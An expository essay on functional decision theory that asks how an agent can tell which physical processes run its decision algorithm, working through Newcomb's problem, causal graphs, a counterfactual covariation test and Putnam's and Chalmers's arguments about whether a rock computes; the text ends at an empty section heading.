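# Identifying an agent's instances by asking what would change if its algorithm's output were different

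## Why does a decision theory need to know where an agent's algorithm is running?

Under functional decision theory, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, so it has to know which physical processes run the procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed the theory in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as a replacement for the two standard theories, causal and evidential decision theory. The agent's own brain runs its procedure, and presumably so does a faithful simulation of that brain on a computer, but a rock presumably does not. One proposal counts a process as running the procedure exactly when the process would behave differently if the procedure's output were different.

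### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. Nozick asked readers to imagine having enormous confidence in a being's power to predict their choices. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor is right 99% of the time.

An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only box B ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor put the million in box B if she expected the agent to one-box, and left box B empty if she expected the agent to two-box. She has since left, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares allow her to predict in several ways, including with a mental model, notes on scratch paper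 or a computer simulation. Suppose that she simulated the agent, that her predictions are right 99% of the time whichever choice the agent makes, and that the agent knows all this. The dollar amounts represent how much the agent values each outcome.

| | She expected one-boxing (B is full) | She expected two-boxing (B is empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

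The structure of this contrived-looking set-up also appears when two psychological twins in separate rooms each choose to cooperate or defect. If the twin's choice replaces the prediction, the payoffs in the table stay the same: $1,000,000 each if both cooperate, $1,000 each if both defect, and $1,001,000 for a lone defector, whose twin gets nothing. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out this equivalence in 1979.

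### Three ways to evaluate the choice

Causal, evidential and functional decision theorists all want the agent to maximise expected utility. For each act, the agent multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The theorists disagree about which probability to use.

Evidential decision theorists use ordinary conditional probability, the probability that box B is full given that the agent performs the act. One-boxing is strong evidence of a full box, and two-boxing is strong evidence of an empty one:

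One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So the evidential agent one-boxes. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for its first sum, but their own probabilities give $990,000.)

Causal decision theorists reply that a good decision should produce good outcomes, and that producing evidence of them is worth nothing. The predictor finished her work long ago, so the probability that B is full, call it *p*, stays the same whichever act the agent performs:

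One-boxing: *p* × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of *p*, so the agent does not need to know *p*. But the predictor can follow this reasoning too. She foresees two-boxing and leaves B empty, so the causal agent typically gets only $1,000. Causal decision theorists know this and answer that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* also includes a more conciliatory reply, that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor arrives, even though one-boxing remains irrational when choosing.

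Functional decision theorists treat a choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) have the agent consider which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's simulation runs the agent's procedure on the agent's situation. If the procedure outputs "one-box", the agent one-boxes, and the simulation also output "one-box", except in the 1% of cases where the prediction is wrong. The expected values are therefore $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

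Functional decision theory can look like evidential decision theory in different words, but a blackmail case in *Cheating Death in Damascus* separates them. An accurate and honest predictor finds out whether a house has termites, which would cost the owner $1,000,000. She then sends a letter asking for $1,000, but only if the house has no termites and the owner will pay, or the house has termites and the owner will refuse. An evidential agent who gets the letter pays, because paying is then proof that the house has no termites. A causal agent refuses. A functional agent also refuses, because the termites do not depend on anyone's decision procedure. Being ready to pay changes which owners receive a letter, but not which houses have termites. Functional decision theory therefore needs a way to represent that the agent's choice varies with the predictor's forecast but not with the termites.

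### Causal graphs and interventions

The notation comes from the study of causation, where a causal graph is a diagram with a node for each variable in a system and an arrow from one node to another wherever the first variable directly affects the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. Arrows run from the gas connection and the knob to the gas level, from the gas level and the igniter to the flame, and from the flame and the presence of meat to how well the meat cooks. Each node has an equation. For instance, the flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if pressed, 0 if not). If the gas is connected, the knob is set to 3, the igniter is pressed and there is meat on the grill, the equations give a flame of 3 and well-done meat.

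To work out what would happen if the flame were at 1, we can intervene on it, which means setting its node to 1, cutting the arrows that lead into the node, and recomputing everything downstream. Pouring in kerosene and lighting it with a match would be a physical way to do this, since the flame would no longer depend on the gas. The meat comes out rare, but the knob stays at 3 because it is upstream of the flame. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose version Yudkowsky and Soares adopt, writes this intervention as *do*(Flame = 1). It differs from learning that the flame is at 1, which would lead someone to suspect that the knob was on low.

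In a causal decision theorist's graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's predisposition has one arrow to the act and another to the prediction. The prediction leads to box B, and both the act and box B lead to the payoff. The agent evaluates one-boxing by setting the act to "one-box". This cuts the arrow from predisposition to act and leaves the predisposition and prediction unchanged, so the probability that box B contains the money stays the same. Two-boxing therefore has a $1,000 advantage, whatever that probability is.

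Pearl's method doesn't specify which node the agent should set. In the blog post *Decision theory*, Salamon (2009) lists three candidates: the agent's act, its physical innards (the circuitry between its senses and its movements), and the output of the algorithm it runs. Setting the innards is enough to make the agent one-box when the predictor has scanned its brain, because the innards then cause the forecast. But in the twins' game, the other player may never have scanned the agent and may merely happen to run the same algorithm. No physical path then leads from the agent's innards to that player's choice, so an agent that sets its innards will defect. An agent that sets the algorithm's output will cooperate if it thinks the other player is sufficiently likely to run the same algorithm.

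### The node for f(x)

Functional decision theorists set the output of the agent's decision function *f*, the mathematical function from situations to choices that describes how the agent decides. Its output in situation *x* is *f*(*x*). In the graph for Newcomb's problem, *f*(*x*) is at the top, with one arrow to the agent's act and another to the prediction. As before, the prediction leads to box B, and the act and box B lead to the payoff. To evaluate one-boxing, the agent sets *f*(*x*) to "one-box" and recomputes. The act becomes one-boxing, and the probability that box B is full becomes 0.99. Setting *f*(*x*) to "two-box" makes that probability 0.01. These probabilities give expected payoffs of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

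An agent following Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory accepts ordinary physics. It thinks only that it would be foolish to imagine its function giving a different answer while a competent forecast of that answer stayed the same. This doesn't require it to believe that a signal travels back in time to the predictor.

Whether one-boxing is better depends on the arrow from *f*(*x*) to the prediction. Without it, box B is full with some fixed probability *p* whatever value *f*(*x*) takes, so the causal argument applies unchanged and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. With the arrow, if the predictor is right with probability *q*, one-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 − *q* × $1,000,000, so one-boxing is better whenever *q* exceeds 0.5005.

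A predictor's good track record also doesn't justify drawing an arrow from the algorithm's output to the forecast. *Cheating Death in Damascus* has a variant of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed functional agent who knows this sees that the forecast doesn't depend on its algorithm's output, and takes both boxes. This predictor could be as accurate about blue-eyed people as one who simulates each of them in full, though the two arrive at their forecasts differently.

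### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation behind these arrows subjunctive dependence. By their definition, when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviours subjunctively depend on that function. For example, if two calculators are both computing 6288 + 1048, anyone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other will too, although neither affects the other. Hardware errors, such as a cosmic ray upsetting a circuit, weaken this dependence without removing it, so the definition can also cover a predictor that is 99% accurate.

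Two calculators on Earth might agree because of a shared history, so Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two on different sides of the universe, one built by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. The displays would still agree, and it would be odd to call the reason a cause. Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. When a scribe in Paris writes down what a calculator displays, her writing depends on the display causally, and also subjunctively, because she would write something different if the display were different. A coincidence is not subjunctive dependence. For example, if calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

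The scribe and the colours involve ordinary suppositions, since somebody could have bought a green calculator. But if a function gives "cooperate" for a certain input, it does so of logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 must equal 7336. An agent that asks what would follow if *f*(*x*) had a different value is therefore reasoning from an impossibility, and nobody has an accepted theory of how to do that. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of their theory relative to causal decision theory, but they consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false.

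### Function, algorithm and process

Writers on the subject use "function", "algorithm" and "process" interchangeably, though the words mean different things. A function pairs inputs with outputs. Addition pairs 6288 and 1048 with 7336, at no particular place or time. An algorithm is a procedure for getting from the input to the output, and one function usually has many of them. A schoolchild might add column by column and carry, while someone else might start at 6288 and count up 1,048 steps. A physical process happens somewhere. For example, current flows through a chip in Paris, or neurons fire in an agent's head. A process that runs the agent's algorithm is an instance of it.

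How many instances an agent has depends on whether we identify them by function or by algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares define subjunctive dependence by function, so two calculators that compute the same function are subjunctively dependent even if their designs differ. Levinstein and Soares mostly refer to the algorithm, but they also want to include processes that run a very similar one, since a predictor may use a decent but imperfect approximation of the agent. They concede that there is not yet a full theory of similarity between algorithms.

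An algorithm is abstract, and only the physical process that runs it has a location. Readers of Salamon's post had trouble with this immediately. One commenter asked where to find the machine that runs both in the agent's head and in the predictor's, and another asked what "where" could mean for a mathematical abstraction. Someone in the thread also suggested dropping the abstraction and comparing the two physical processes directly, as we can recognise two similar plants without positing an ideal plant. Yudkowsky and Soares are agnostic about whether functions exist as objects and say they posit one to simplify the exposition. But their agent still needs a graph in which arrows lead from *f*(*x*) to some physical events and not to others.

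Someone unsure whether to draw an arrow from a gas grill's knob to its flame in a causal graph can turn the knob and watch. Pearl worked out general methods for recovering causal structure from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence, and their equations take a finished graph as an input. They call working out that structure perhaps the largest open problem in the study of their theory. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) also states that there is no method for detecting such dependencies from raw data. Nobody can give *f*(*x*) another value and see what changes, so there must be some other justification for drawing an arrow from *f*(*x*) to the chips in the predictor's computer but not to a rock in her garden.

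## What does the covariation test say?

Levinstein and Soares conclude in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that when a function runs in several places, "all instantiations of that function will counterfactually co-vary". If the function's output were different, every process that runs it would behave differently. In the twins' game, their agent already knows that the other player runs a close approximation of her algorithm, so she infers that the other player's choice would change with hers.

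The covariation test reverses this inference. To find out whether a process runs the agent's algorithm, one asks whether it would behave differently if *f*(*x*) were different. The process is an instance if and only if it would. Levinstein and Soares's claim allows for things that change with *f*(*x*) without running the algorithm, such as a scribe copying down a simulation's answer. Read as a definition, the test counts the scribe as an instance.

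Other writers come close to this definition. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who imagines changes in "all and only those things that subjunctively depend" on her decision procedure's output. But they define that dependence in terms of what systems compute, so they need to know what a system computes before they know whether it would change. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) summarises the theory differently. On this account, the non-causal correlations that matter are those with events that would be different in the impossible worlds where the agent's algorithm has another output. This is nearly the covariation test, but MacAskill is describing which correlations matter to the theory, not what it takes to run an algorithm. The nearest formal relative is Kosoy and Appel's construction in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which determines which computations the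 physical universe executes. The plain-language definition is best treated as a proposal without an author.

### The test as a formula

Let *P* be a physical process, and let *a* stand for any output that *f* might give in situation *x*. Write *B*(*P*, *a*) for how *P* would behave if *f*(*x*) were *a*. When *a* is the actual output, this is just what *P* does. For any other *a*, it is what *P* would do under a logical intervention, the supposition that *f*(*x*) has a value it does not have. The test is then:

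*P* is an instance if and only if *B*(*P*, *a*) ≠ *B*(*P*, *f*(*x*)) for some output *a*.

Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem one-boxes, and the predictor's simulation printed "one-box". If *f*(*x*) were "two-box", the simulation would have printed "two-box", so the simulation passes the test. The predictor who looks only at eye colour would make the same forecast whatever *f*(*x*) was, so her forecast fails. The termites in the blackmail case fail for the same reason.

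The test needs a small adjustment for a fallible simulation, which has no single behaviour for each output. We can let *B*(*P*, *a*) be a set of probabilities instead. If *f*(*x*) were "one-box", the simulation would print "one-box" with probability 0.99. If *f*(*x*) were "two-box", it would print "one-box" with probability 0.01. These probabilities differ, so the simulation passes.

This version also helps with one of MacAskill's objections. He imagines a physical process that influences both the agent's choice and the contents of box B, and gradually makes it more like a predictor. At some point, he argues, a tiny change in the process must turn it from a mere statistical regularity into something that runs the right algorithm, and the theory's advice must jump from two-boxing to one-boxing. He finds this jump implausible. But let *r* be the probability that box B is full if *f*(*x*) is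 "one-box", and *s* the probability that it is full if *f*(*x*) is "two-box". One-boxing is worth *r* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *s* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so one-boxing is better whenever *r* − *s* is more than 0.001. The dependence *r* − *s* can grow smoothly from zero. The advice still changes abruptly, but it does so where the two options are worth the same amount, so an agent that chooses wrongly near that point loses almost nothing. One commenter on MacAskill's post compared this to a traveller who switches hotels once the price of the more expensive one has gradually fallen far enough, which nobody finds strange.

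Whether something counts as an instance still changes abruptly, because any difference between *r* and *s*, however small, is enough to pass the test. An agent choosing between boxes also needs to know how large the difference is.

### How much has to change?

The formula requires a change for *some* other output, which is the most lenient version of the test. A stricter version requires a change for every other output. An even stricter version requires a fixed one-to-one correspondence between outputs and behaviours, so that someone who knew the correspondence could read the output off the process. Four things connected with the sum 6288 + 1048 = 7336 show how the versions can give different results.

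| | Would it change for some other sum? | Would it change for every other sum? | Would each sum produce its own behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The display of a calculator adding the numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An alarm that adds the numbers and sounds unless the total is 7336 | Yes | Yes | No |
| A lamp that adds the numbers and lights up if the total is even | Yes | No | No |
| The colour of the calculator's case | No | No | No |

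If the sum were 7337, the lamp would be off, but if it were 7338, the lamp would be on, as it is now. The alarm would sound in both cases, so it distinguishes the true sum from the others but not the others from each other.

All three versions agree in Newcomb's problem because there are only two outputs. A process that changes for one alternative therefore changes for every alternative, and its two behaviours correspond one-to-one with the two outputs. The versions can disagree only when the agent has three or more options. Levinstein and Soares give a case with three, in which an agent trying to avoid a meeting with Death can stay in Damascus, flee to Aleppo or climb Olympus. Suppose the agent's function outputs "Aleppo", and a predictor writes down only whether the agent will leave Damascus. Her note would change if the output were "Damascus" but not if it were "Olympus", so she passes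 the lenient version and fails the other two.

Neither verdict helps the agent much, because the agent needs to know what the note would say for each of the three options. The values of *B*(*P*, *a*) across the options contain this information, but the yes-or-no answer leaves most of it out.

How much a fixed correspondence rules out depends on what "fixed" means. If we may choose a new correspondence for every situation, finding one is easy, because we can pair behaviours with outputs however we like as long as the behaviours all differ. It is much harder to find a single rule that works in every situation, such as "the display shows the sum in ordinary decimal notation".

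### Outputs and inner workings

So far, "behaviour" has meant the final output. Two calculators that add by different methods both show 7336, and both would show something else if the sum were different. If only the display counts, both are instances of addition. A commenter in *I want to review FDT are my criticisms legitimate* wants a decision theory to recognise cases like this, where two decision algorithms are built differently but are functionally equivalent. If a predictor reaches the agent's answer by a shortcut, the forecast still varies with the agent's choice, and the agent would lose money by ignoring that relationship.

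There are also reasons to apply the test to a system's internal states as well as its outputs. A calculator with a dead screen may still add correctly in its circuits, but its screen stays blank whatever the sum is. It passes the test only if the circuits count.

The same thing can happen with a predictor. MacAskill imagines one who knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft of MacAskill's critique, replied with a Scottish agent whose two-boxing has something to do with a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. He suggested that if this agent's algorithm output "one-box", that 10% might one-box as well, though perhaps not enough to tip the prediction. Suppose the predictor's files show that 65% of Scots two-box, and she forecasts whatever the majority does. On Demski's supposition the figure would drop to 55%, and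 her forecast would stay the same. Her files therefore pass the test, but her forecast, which is the only one of the two that affects the money, fails it.

Requiring the inner steps to match the agent's own would be much more demanding, and supposing that *f*(*x*) is different doesn't determine what those steps would be. To add 6288 and 1048 by columns, we first add 8 + 8 = 16, write 6 and carry 1. If the total were 7337, 8 + 8 might be 17, or the columns might be right and the last step wrong. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* raises the same problem for functional decision theory itself. Imagining that the theory recommends two-boxing could mean imagining that it uses a different procedure, that it differs for this one input only, that its name refers to something else, or that the laws of logic have changed. We can leave much of this unspecified if only the final output counts, but not if the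 inner steps have to match.

### Two calculators and a minus sign

MacAskill's main argument against functional decision theory's talk of algorithms uses two calculators. One is ordinary. The other comes from a foreign land and is identical, except that it shows a minus sign only when the ordinary one doesn't. For 6288 + 1048, the ordinary one shows 7336 and the foreign one shows −7336.

Whether the two calculators run the same algorithm depends on what the foreigners mean by "−". If they use it as we do, their calculator adds the numbers and then outputs the negative of the answer, so it runs a different algorithm from ours. If they write "−" in front of positive numbers and leave it off negative ones, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks no further fact settles the matter, because which algorithm a physical process runs depends on how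 someone interprets its inputs and outputs. He applies this to Newcomb's problem. If he is right, the predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm on one interpretation and not on another, so the agent should one-box on the first and two-box on the second.

We can apply the covariation test to the two calculators without interpreting the foreign minus sign. If 6288 + 1048 were 7337 instead of 7336, the ordinary calculator would show 7337 and the foreign one would show −7337. Both displays would change, so both calculators pass. They also pass the strictest version of the test, because the single rule "reverse the sign" translates one display into the other for every sum. For example, 1048 − 6288 is −5240, which the foreign calculator shows as 5240, and if the answer were −5241, it would show 5241.

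*Pondering computation in the real world* has a similar example, a half adder, which is a circuit that adds two binary digits and shows the result with red and green lights. Somebody who swaps the labels on the lights can no longer read the result as a sum, but the circuit hasn't changed. If one plus one were something else, the lights would be different under either labelling.

One commenter on MacAskill's post gave a related reply. The commenter called the calculators "clearly isomorphic", meaning that a one-to-one translation between them preserves how they work, as it would if one of them used another numbering system. Nobody then has to decide whether their algorithms are "the same". In the commenter's example, an agent outputs "two-box" while its simulation outputs "deux boites". The agent compares the pair "one-box" and "une boite" with the pair "two-box" and "deux boites", and prefers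 the first pair.

The isomorphism does not favour either calculator, though. In a discussion of the example, a defender of functional decision theory suggested that the foreign calculator contains the ordinary one's function, since it has to work out the true sum before it reverses the sign. Another commenter asked why we shouldn't say instead that the ordinary calculator works out the negated sum and then drops the minus sign. The covariation test can't settle this. If we suppose that the sum is 7337, we would normally also suppose that the negated sum is −7337, so both calculators count as instances of both addition and negated addition. This concedes a point to MacAskill, because the test doesn't assign each process a single algorithm. But a functional agent doesn't need a single algorithm for each process to work out which things vary with its output.

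The test also still depends on notation. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* points out that one way to imagine "6288 + 1048 = 7336" being false is to imagine that everything to the right of the equals sign is in base 16, where the sum is written 1CA8. Displays might then change even though the arithmetic hasn't. Anyone applying the test has to suppose that the sum is a different number while the way of writing numbers stays the same.

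### A copy that does the opposite

A similar case to the foreign calculator is a copy of the agent with an extra component that reverses its choice, so that it defects when the agent cooperates and vice versa. The copy would act differently if the agent's function had the other output, so it passes every version of the test that allows a translation. It would fail only if the test required an instance to do the *same* thing as the agent.

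Insisting on this would be a mistake for an agent playing the twins' game against the copy. If the agent cooperates, the copy defects and the agent gets nothing. If the agent defects, the copy cooperates and the agent gets $1,001,000. An agent that treated the copy as a stranger would also defect, but would have the wrong expectations. A causal graph should represent the copy with an arrow from *f*(*x*) to the copy's act and an equation that reverses the value.

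Reversal also shows what is wrong with MacAskill's conclusion about Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor's machine runs the agent's procedure without error but may have the reversing component. The predictor may know about the component and correct for it, or she may accept the printout uncorrected.

| | If *f*(*x*) is "one-box" | If *f*(*x*) is "two-box" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copy | Prints "one-box", B is full, agent gets $1,000,000 | Prints "two-box", B is empty, agent gets $1,000 |
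| Reversed copy, predictor corrects for it | Prints "two-box", B is full, agent gets $1,000,000 | Prints "one-box", B is empty, agent gets $1,000 |
| Reversed copy, predictor takes it at face value | Prints "two-box", B is empty, agent gets $0 | Prints "one-box", B is full, agent gets $1,001,000 |

The agent should one-box in the first two cases and two-box in the third. The machine prints the same words in the last two cases, so the correct choice depends on a physical fact about the predictor, namely whether she puts money in the box when she reads the words, and not on what the words "really" mean. Redescribing the printout without changing what the predictor does with it doesn't change the agent's decision problem.

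### A twin in a relabelled language

In 2026 a commenter answered MacAskill's example with a twins' game in which the twin's code looks different from the agent's. The agent sits in a red room and runs on a program written in C. The twin sits in a blue room and runs on a program in an invented language that is just like C, except that capital and lower-case letters have swapped meanings.

The agent assumes that its program outputs "cooperate" and deduces what follows. Some sequence of computing steps must lead to this output. Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout the sequence gives another valid computation, so the program would also cooperate in the blue room. The agent can also prove that translating a program from C into the relabelled language never changes its behaviour, so the twin cooperates too. If the agent instead assumes "defect", the same reasoning shows that the twin defects.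 The agent therefore compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and cooperates.

By the commenter's own criterion, two programs run the same algorithm if knowing the output of one helps someone work out the output of the other. This isn't much help for a pocket calculator, since anybody can do the sum directly. The commenter admits that the criterion works only for programs hard enough to run that knowing the other program's output saves work. But an agent looking for its own instances always meets this condition, since it doesn't know what it will choose until it has finished deliberating.

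Here the agent asks what it could deduce from an assumption that may well be true, so this is not quite the covariation test. It can use ordinary proofs and doesn't yet have to reason about an impossibility. The criterion would be too broad if it allowed every kind of evidence. A person who learned that she was going to two-box might conclude that she probably has blue eyes, and the predictor who looks at eye colour would then meet the criterion. The commenter denies relying on statistical correlation and uses only steps that the agent can prove.

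The example also shows that the formula, as written, does not specify at which inputs we should suppose *f* to be different. The two players have different inputs, since one sees a red room and the other a blue one. Call the agent's situation *x* and the twin's *y*. If we suppose that *f* is different only at *x*, then *f*(*y*) is unchanged, the twin does what he would have done anyway, and he fails the test. He passes only if we extend the supposition to situations that differ from *x* only in ways the function ignores, such as the colour of the walls. The agent's proof justifies extending it in this case.

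### What is left to interpretation

The test depends on how a process would behave rather than on what its symbols mean, but somebody still has to decide what counts as behaviour. The commenter who called the calculators isomorphic noted that an agent and its simulation have different weights, use different amounts of power, and run at different times and probably at different speeds. The commenter said these differences would matter if the contents of box B depended on any of them. The contents don't, so the agent can ignore the differences and compare the choices.

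The test's result also depends on how finely we describe things. If we record only whether the calculator's screen is on, its behaviour would be the same whatever the sum was, so a working calculator fails the test. If we record everything, down to each photon, far too many things pass. On a typical digital display, a 6 lights up more bars than a 7, so if the sum were 7337, the display would be slightly dimmer and the desk beneath it slightly darker. The desk would then be an instance of addition. We could rule it out by describing desks more coarsely, but we would be doing so because we already think desks don't add.

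The agent's own outputs can also be described more or less finely. If *f* outputs only "one-box" or "two-box", a predictor who writes down one or the other passes even the strictest version of the test. If *f* also specifies which hand the agent uses, the same predictor fails that version, because her note would be the same for either hand.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post from July 2026, ties these decisions to the agent's interests. On this view, the agent should look for an "exploitable isomorphism", one where it understands the inputs and outputs and knows how changing them would affect the world, and so its own payoff. This explains why the printout matters in Newcomb's problem and the shade of the desk does not. It also means that whether something is an instance depends on the agent, since one agent may be able to exploit a correspondence that another cannot understand.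 That may be acceptable for choosing between boxes, but Demski replied to MacAskill that he needs a fact about which computations are running for other purposes, such as saying whether an organism is suffering. Whether it suffers should not depend on what some other agent can exploit.

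## Does the test stop a rock from counting as an instance?

A desk under a calculator catches some of its light, but a rock in the predictor's garden has no such link to the agent's decision, so a usable test should exclude it. Excluding it is difficult because of what are called triviality arguments. Some philosophers have argued that, on a popular account of what it takes for a physical system to compute something, nearly everything, including rocks and walls, computes nearly everything.

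### Putnam's rock

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the best-known proof in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988). Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, quotes the proof at length and answers it. The proof is about finite automata, which are machines with a finite number of states and a rule for which state comes next. The simplest kind has no input or output, like a traffic light that goes from red to green to amber and back to red.

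Putnam's own example has two states and runs from 12:00 to 12:07. With the traffic light, the proof goes as follows.

1. Take a rock and divide the seven minutes into seven intervals. Let *s*1 be the set of all the exact physical conditions that the rock passes through in the first minute, *s*2 the set for the second minute, and so on up to *s*7.
2. No two sets overlap. Light and gravity from the rock's changing surroundings keep altering it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same condition twice.
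3. Group the sets. Call the rock's state *a* if its condition is in *s*1, *s*4 or *s*7, *b* if it is in *s*2 or *s*5, and *c* if it is in *s*3 or *s*6.
4. Pair *a* with red, *b* with green and *c* with amber.

| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of conditions | *s*1 | *s*2 | *s*3 | *s*4 | *s*5 | *s*6 | *s*7 |
| Rock's state | *a* | *b* | *c* | *a* | *b* | *c* | *a* |
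| Traffic light | red | green | amber | red | green | amber | red |

The rock's states now match the traffic light's, minute by minute. If a matching sequence is all it takes to run an automaton, the rock runs the traffic light's program. The steps don't depend on anything specific to rocks or traffic lights, so any system whose exact condition never repeats would run every automaton of this kind.

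Putnam was attacking the view that having a mind means running the right program. If a rock runs every program, then either the rock has a mind or the view is wrong, and Putnam thought the view was wrong. Functional decision theorists have a similar problem. An agent's deliberation, from seeing the boxes to choosing, is also a sequence of states, and the same recipe pairs those states with the states a rock passes through in seven minutes.

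### Searle's wall

Searle reached a similar conclusion, without a detailed proof, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association in March 1990. He claimed that the wall behind him was "right now implementing the Wordstar program", a word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would implement any program, including whatever program the brain runs.

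Searle thought that a tighter definition of computation could probably block this result. His deeper objection was that 0s and 1s are not physical features in the way that mass is. A voltage counts as a 1 only because somebody treats it as one. Chalmers accepts a weak form of this, since most systems run several automata and an observer can choose which of them to talk about. But he argues that whether a particular description is true of the system is still an objective matter. The covariation test seems to avoid Searle's objection, just as it avoided the question of what the foreign calculator's minus sign meant.

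### Requiring the right transitions

Chalmers replies to Putnam that the rock merely happened to go through the right sequence. A working traffic light turns amber after green whatever the weather, but if a cloud had covered the sun at 12:02, the rock would have cooled and might have entered a condition outside all seven sets. Putnam did argue that being in one state determines the rock's next state, but his argument uses information about everything that acts on the rock during the next minute. Chalmers thinks this is cheating, and hardly more interesting than saying that the rock's next state is determined once we fix it.

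An automaton also has transitions that it doesn't use on a particular run. Suppose the traffic light has a fourth state, flashing, which comes up after a power cut and always leads to red. On a day without power cuts the light never flashes, so Putnam's recipe doesn't pair any condition of the rock with flashing. The real light would still go to red if it were flashing, but the rock, which matches only that day's run, has nothing that corresponds to this transition.

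The standard repair is to require the system to make the right transitions from every state and for every input, including those that never come up. In Rescorla's version, from *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, if the system were to enter state *s* and receive input *i*, it would have to go into the state the program assigns to that pair. His example is an elevator with two floors and four buttons. If it were on the first floor with its door closed and somebody pressed "up", it would go to the second floor, and this is true even on a day when nobody uses it.

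A rock warming in the morning sun fails this requirement. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, its temperature rises from *T* to *T* + 1, *T* + 2 and *T* + 3. If we label these four temperatures 0, 1, 0 and 1, the rock seems to be running a circuit that keeps reversing its own output. But a rock at temperature *T* in the evening would cool, so being at *T* doesn't reliably lead to *T* + 1.

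Putnam distrusted counterfactuals in this debate because the leading analysis of them relies on similarity between possible worlds, which he thought was too vague. Chalmers answers that his requirement doesn't involve similarity. The traffic light must turn amber after green no matter how it came to be green, just as a law of gravity must hold in every circumstance and not only between 12:00 and 12:07 today.

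### A clock and a dial

Chalmers goes on to show that a rock needs little extra equipment to meet the repaired requirement. It needs a clock, a part that reliably goes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it. He suggests that radioactive decay might provide one. It also needs a dial, a part that has many possible settings and stays on whichever one it is put on. Marks on a rock would serve as a dial.

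The four-state traffic light shows how this works. During the actual run, the dial is at 1. We label the combinations of clock state and dial setting like this:

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 | Clock at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | red | green | amber | red | green |
| Dial at 2 | flashing | red | green | amber | red |

Each tick of the clock moves the rock one cell to the right, where the label is always the correct next state. If the dial had been at 2 when the clock started, the rock would have been "flashing" and would have gone to "red", as the program requires. The labels therefore give the right transitions even for states that never occurred. Chalmers assumes that the clock never runs out, so that every column has a successor. By the same method, a rock with a clock and a dial runs every automaton that has no input.

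Chalmers concludes that automata without input are the wrong tool for describing minds. They can only follow a fixed sequence of states until they reach a loop, and a videotape of someone's life could do that too. If an automaton has inputs, its next state can depend on what happens to the system. For these automata, Putnam claimed only that a system runs every automaton whose inputs and outputs match its own.

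Chalmers finds that even this limited claim still holds after the repair, provided that the system has a dial and a memory that records all its inputs, such as a video camera. Imagine one machine that prints 0 whatever number we give it, and another that works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. If we add a dial and a recorder to the first machine, it counts as running the second machine's program. This is a problem for anyone who identifies instances by algorithm, but not for those who identify them by function, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, because the two machines compute the same function.

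### States with independent parts

Chalmers gives a stricter account using automata whose states have parts. Suppose a calculator stores a running total in four digit places, each on its own patch of the chip. Its state is a list of four digits, and each digit has a rule for how it changes in response to the others. Chalmers requires each item on the list to have its own physical region, and the system to make the right transition from every combination of values. If we changed only the tens digit, the calculator would have to carry on correctly from the new total. In Putnam's rock, the labels apply to the condition of the whole rock, so no part of it holds a tens digit that we could change.

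Some rigged systems still pass. In one, every part keeps a complete record of what every part was doing a moment before. With three parts, each record triples in length at every step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10^47 times its original length. No real system could store that much. Chalmers nonetheless thinks these systems should be excluded in principle, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the exact wording to others. He also worries that requiring separate regions may be too strict, since an ordinary computer often moves stored values around in memory.

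### Does everything still compute something?

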